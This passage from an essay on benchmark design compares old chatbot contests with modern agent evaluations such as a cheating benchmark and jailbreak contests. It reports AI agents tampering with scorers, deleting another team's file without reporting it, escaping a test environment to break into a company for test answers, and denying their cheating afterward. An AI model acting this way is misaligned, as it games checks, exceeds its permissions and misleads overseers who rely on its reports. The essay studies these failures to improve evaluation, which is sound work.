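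Trained models are much easier to study than contest entries in one respect, because developers can train the same model again under a different scoring rule and compare the results. Nobody could rerun the 1991 contest to see what Weintraub would have entered if the judges had been allowed to type gibberish.

### Remedies and the Gray Swan tracker

Several remedies for the contests' faults are now in use together. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker publishes the results of 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its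 purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4 percent. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the much higher scores of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

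Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This is a sensible precaution, because models learned the Winograd Schema Challenge's style of question from thousands of similar examples. But secrecy doesn't fix a bad scoring rule. The ConvAI2 organizers also hid their test data, and a fixed string of common words still beat every entrant on F1. Hidden tests now also need protection from the systems taking them, which no Loebner organizer had to worry about. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

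Publishing every result prevents the selective reporting that Arena allowed, at least on the tests that Gray Swan runs itself. A developer can still try many versions of a model on its own similar tests and release the one that scores best.

Using several measures helps less when they all reward the same thing. All three of ConvAI2's automatic scores measured how well a program matched what somebody else had said, and the program that led on all three still lost. Seventeen benchmarks are more informative when no single habit improves a model's scores on all of them. A model that refused everything, for example, would get a perfect score on the tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, because they count only the attacks that succeed.

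Models have a harder time fooling judges who can probe than passing a test with fixed questions. In Jones and Bergen's study, the judges who typed strange things were among the best at spotting the model. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. It uses the methods they find in its benchmarks, which therefore change as people discover new ones. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent succeeded. For the most resistant model, the rate was 0.3 percent. At that rate, if attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of success after about 230. A rate per attempt is useful for ranking models, but a company worried about one persistent person needs to know how many attempts a success is likely to take.

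A drawback of probing is that no two models get quite the same questions. A designer could use fixed tests to rank models and open contests to find new failures, as Gray Swan partly does.

Reading the transcripts can change a benchmark result substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1 percent of attempts were honest solutions. Two earlier audits had found less cheating, in 0.3 percent of logs in one and 3.4 percent of successful runs in the other. They covered different runs, so more careful reading may not fully explain the difference.

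Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden behavior and a warning of automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more. Asking models afterward whether they cheated can't replace an audit either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

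Publishing transcripts lets outsiders do this checking, as Shieber did with PC Therapist. But it also helps contestants, as when Hutchens designed HeX by studying old Loebner transcripts, and publishing a transcript of a private test reveals the test. The best compromise is probably to publish the records of a scenario once the organizers have retired it and let independent auditors read the rest.

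The easiest remedy is for designers to enter useless programs, such as one that always says "I don't know", one that refuses every request and one that does nothing at all, and see how they rank. An agent that did no work would never cheat, so it would score zero on Gray Swan's measure and rank above GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't make the ranking of real models wrong, but readers should check how much of the work each agent finished before they choose one. These programs expose only tricks that somebody has thought of, and they are most useful before the rules are final.
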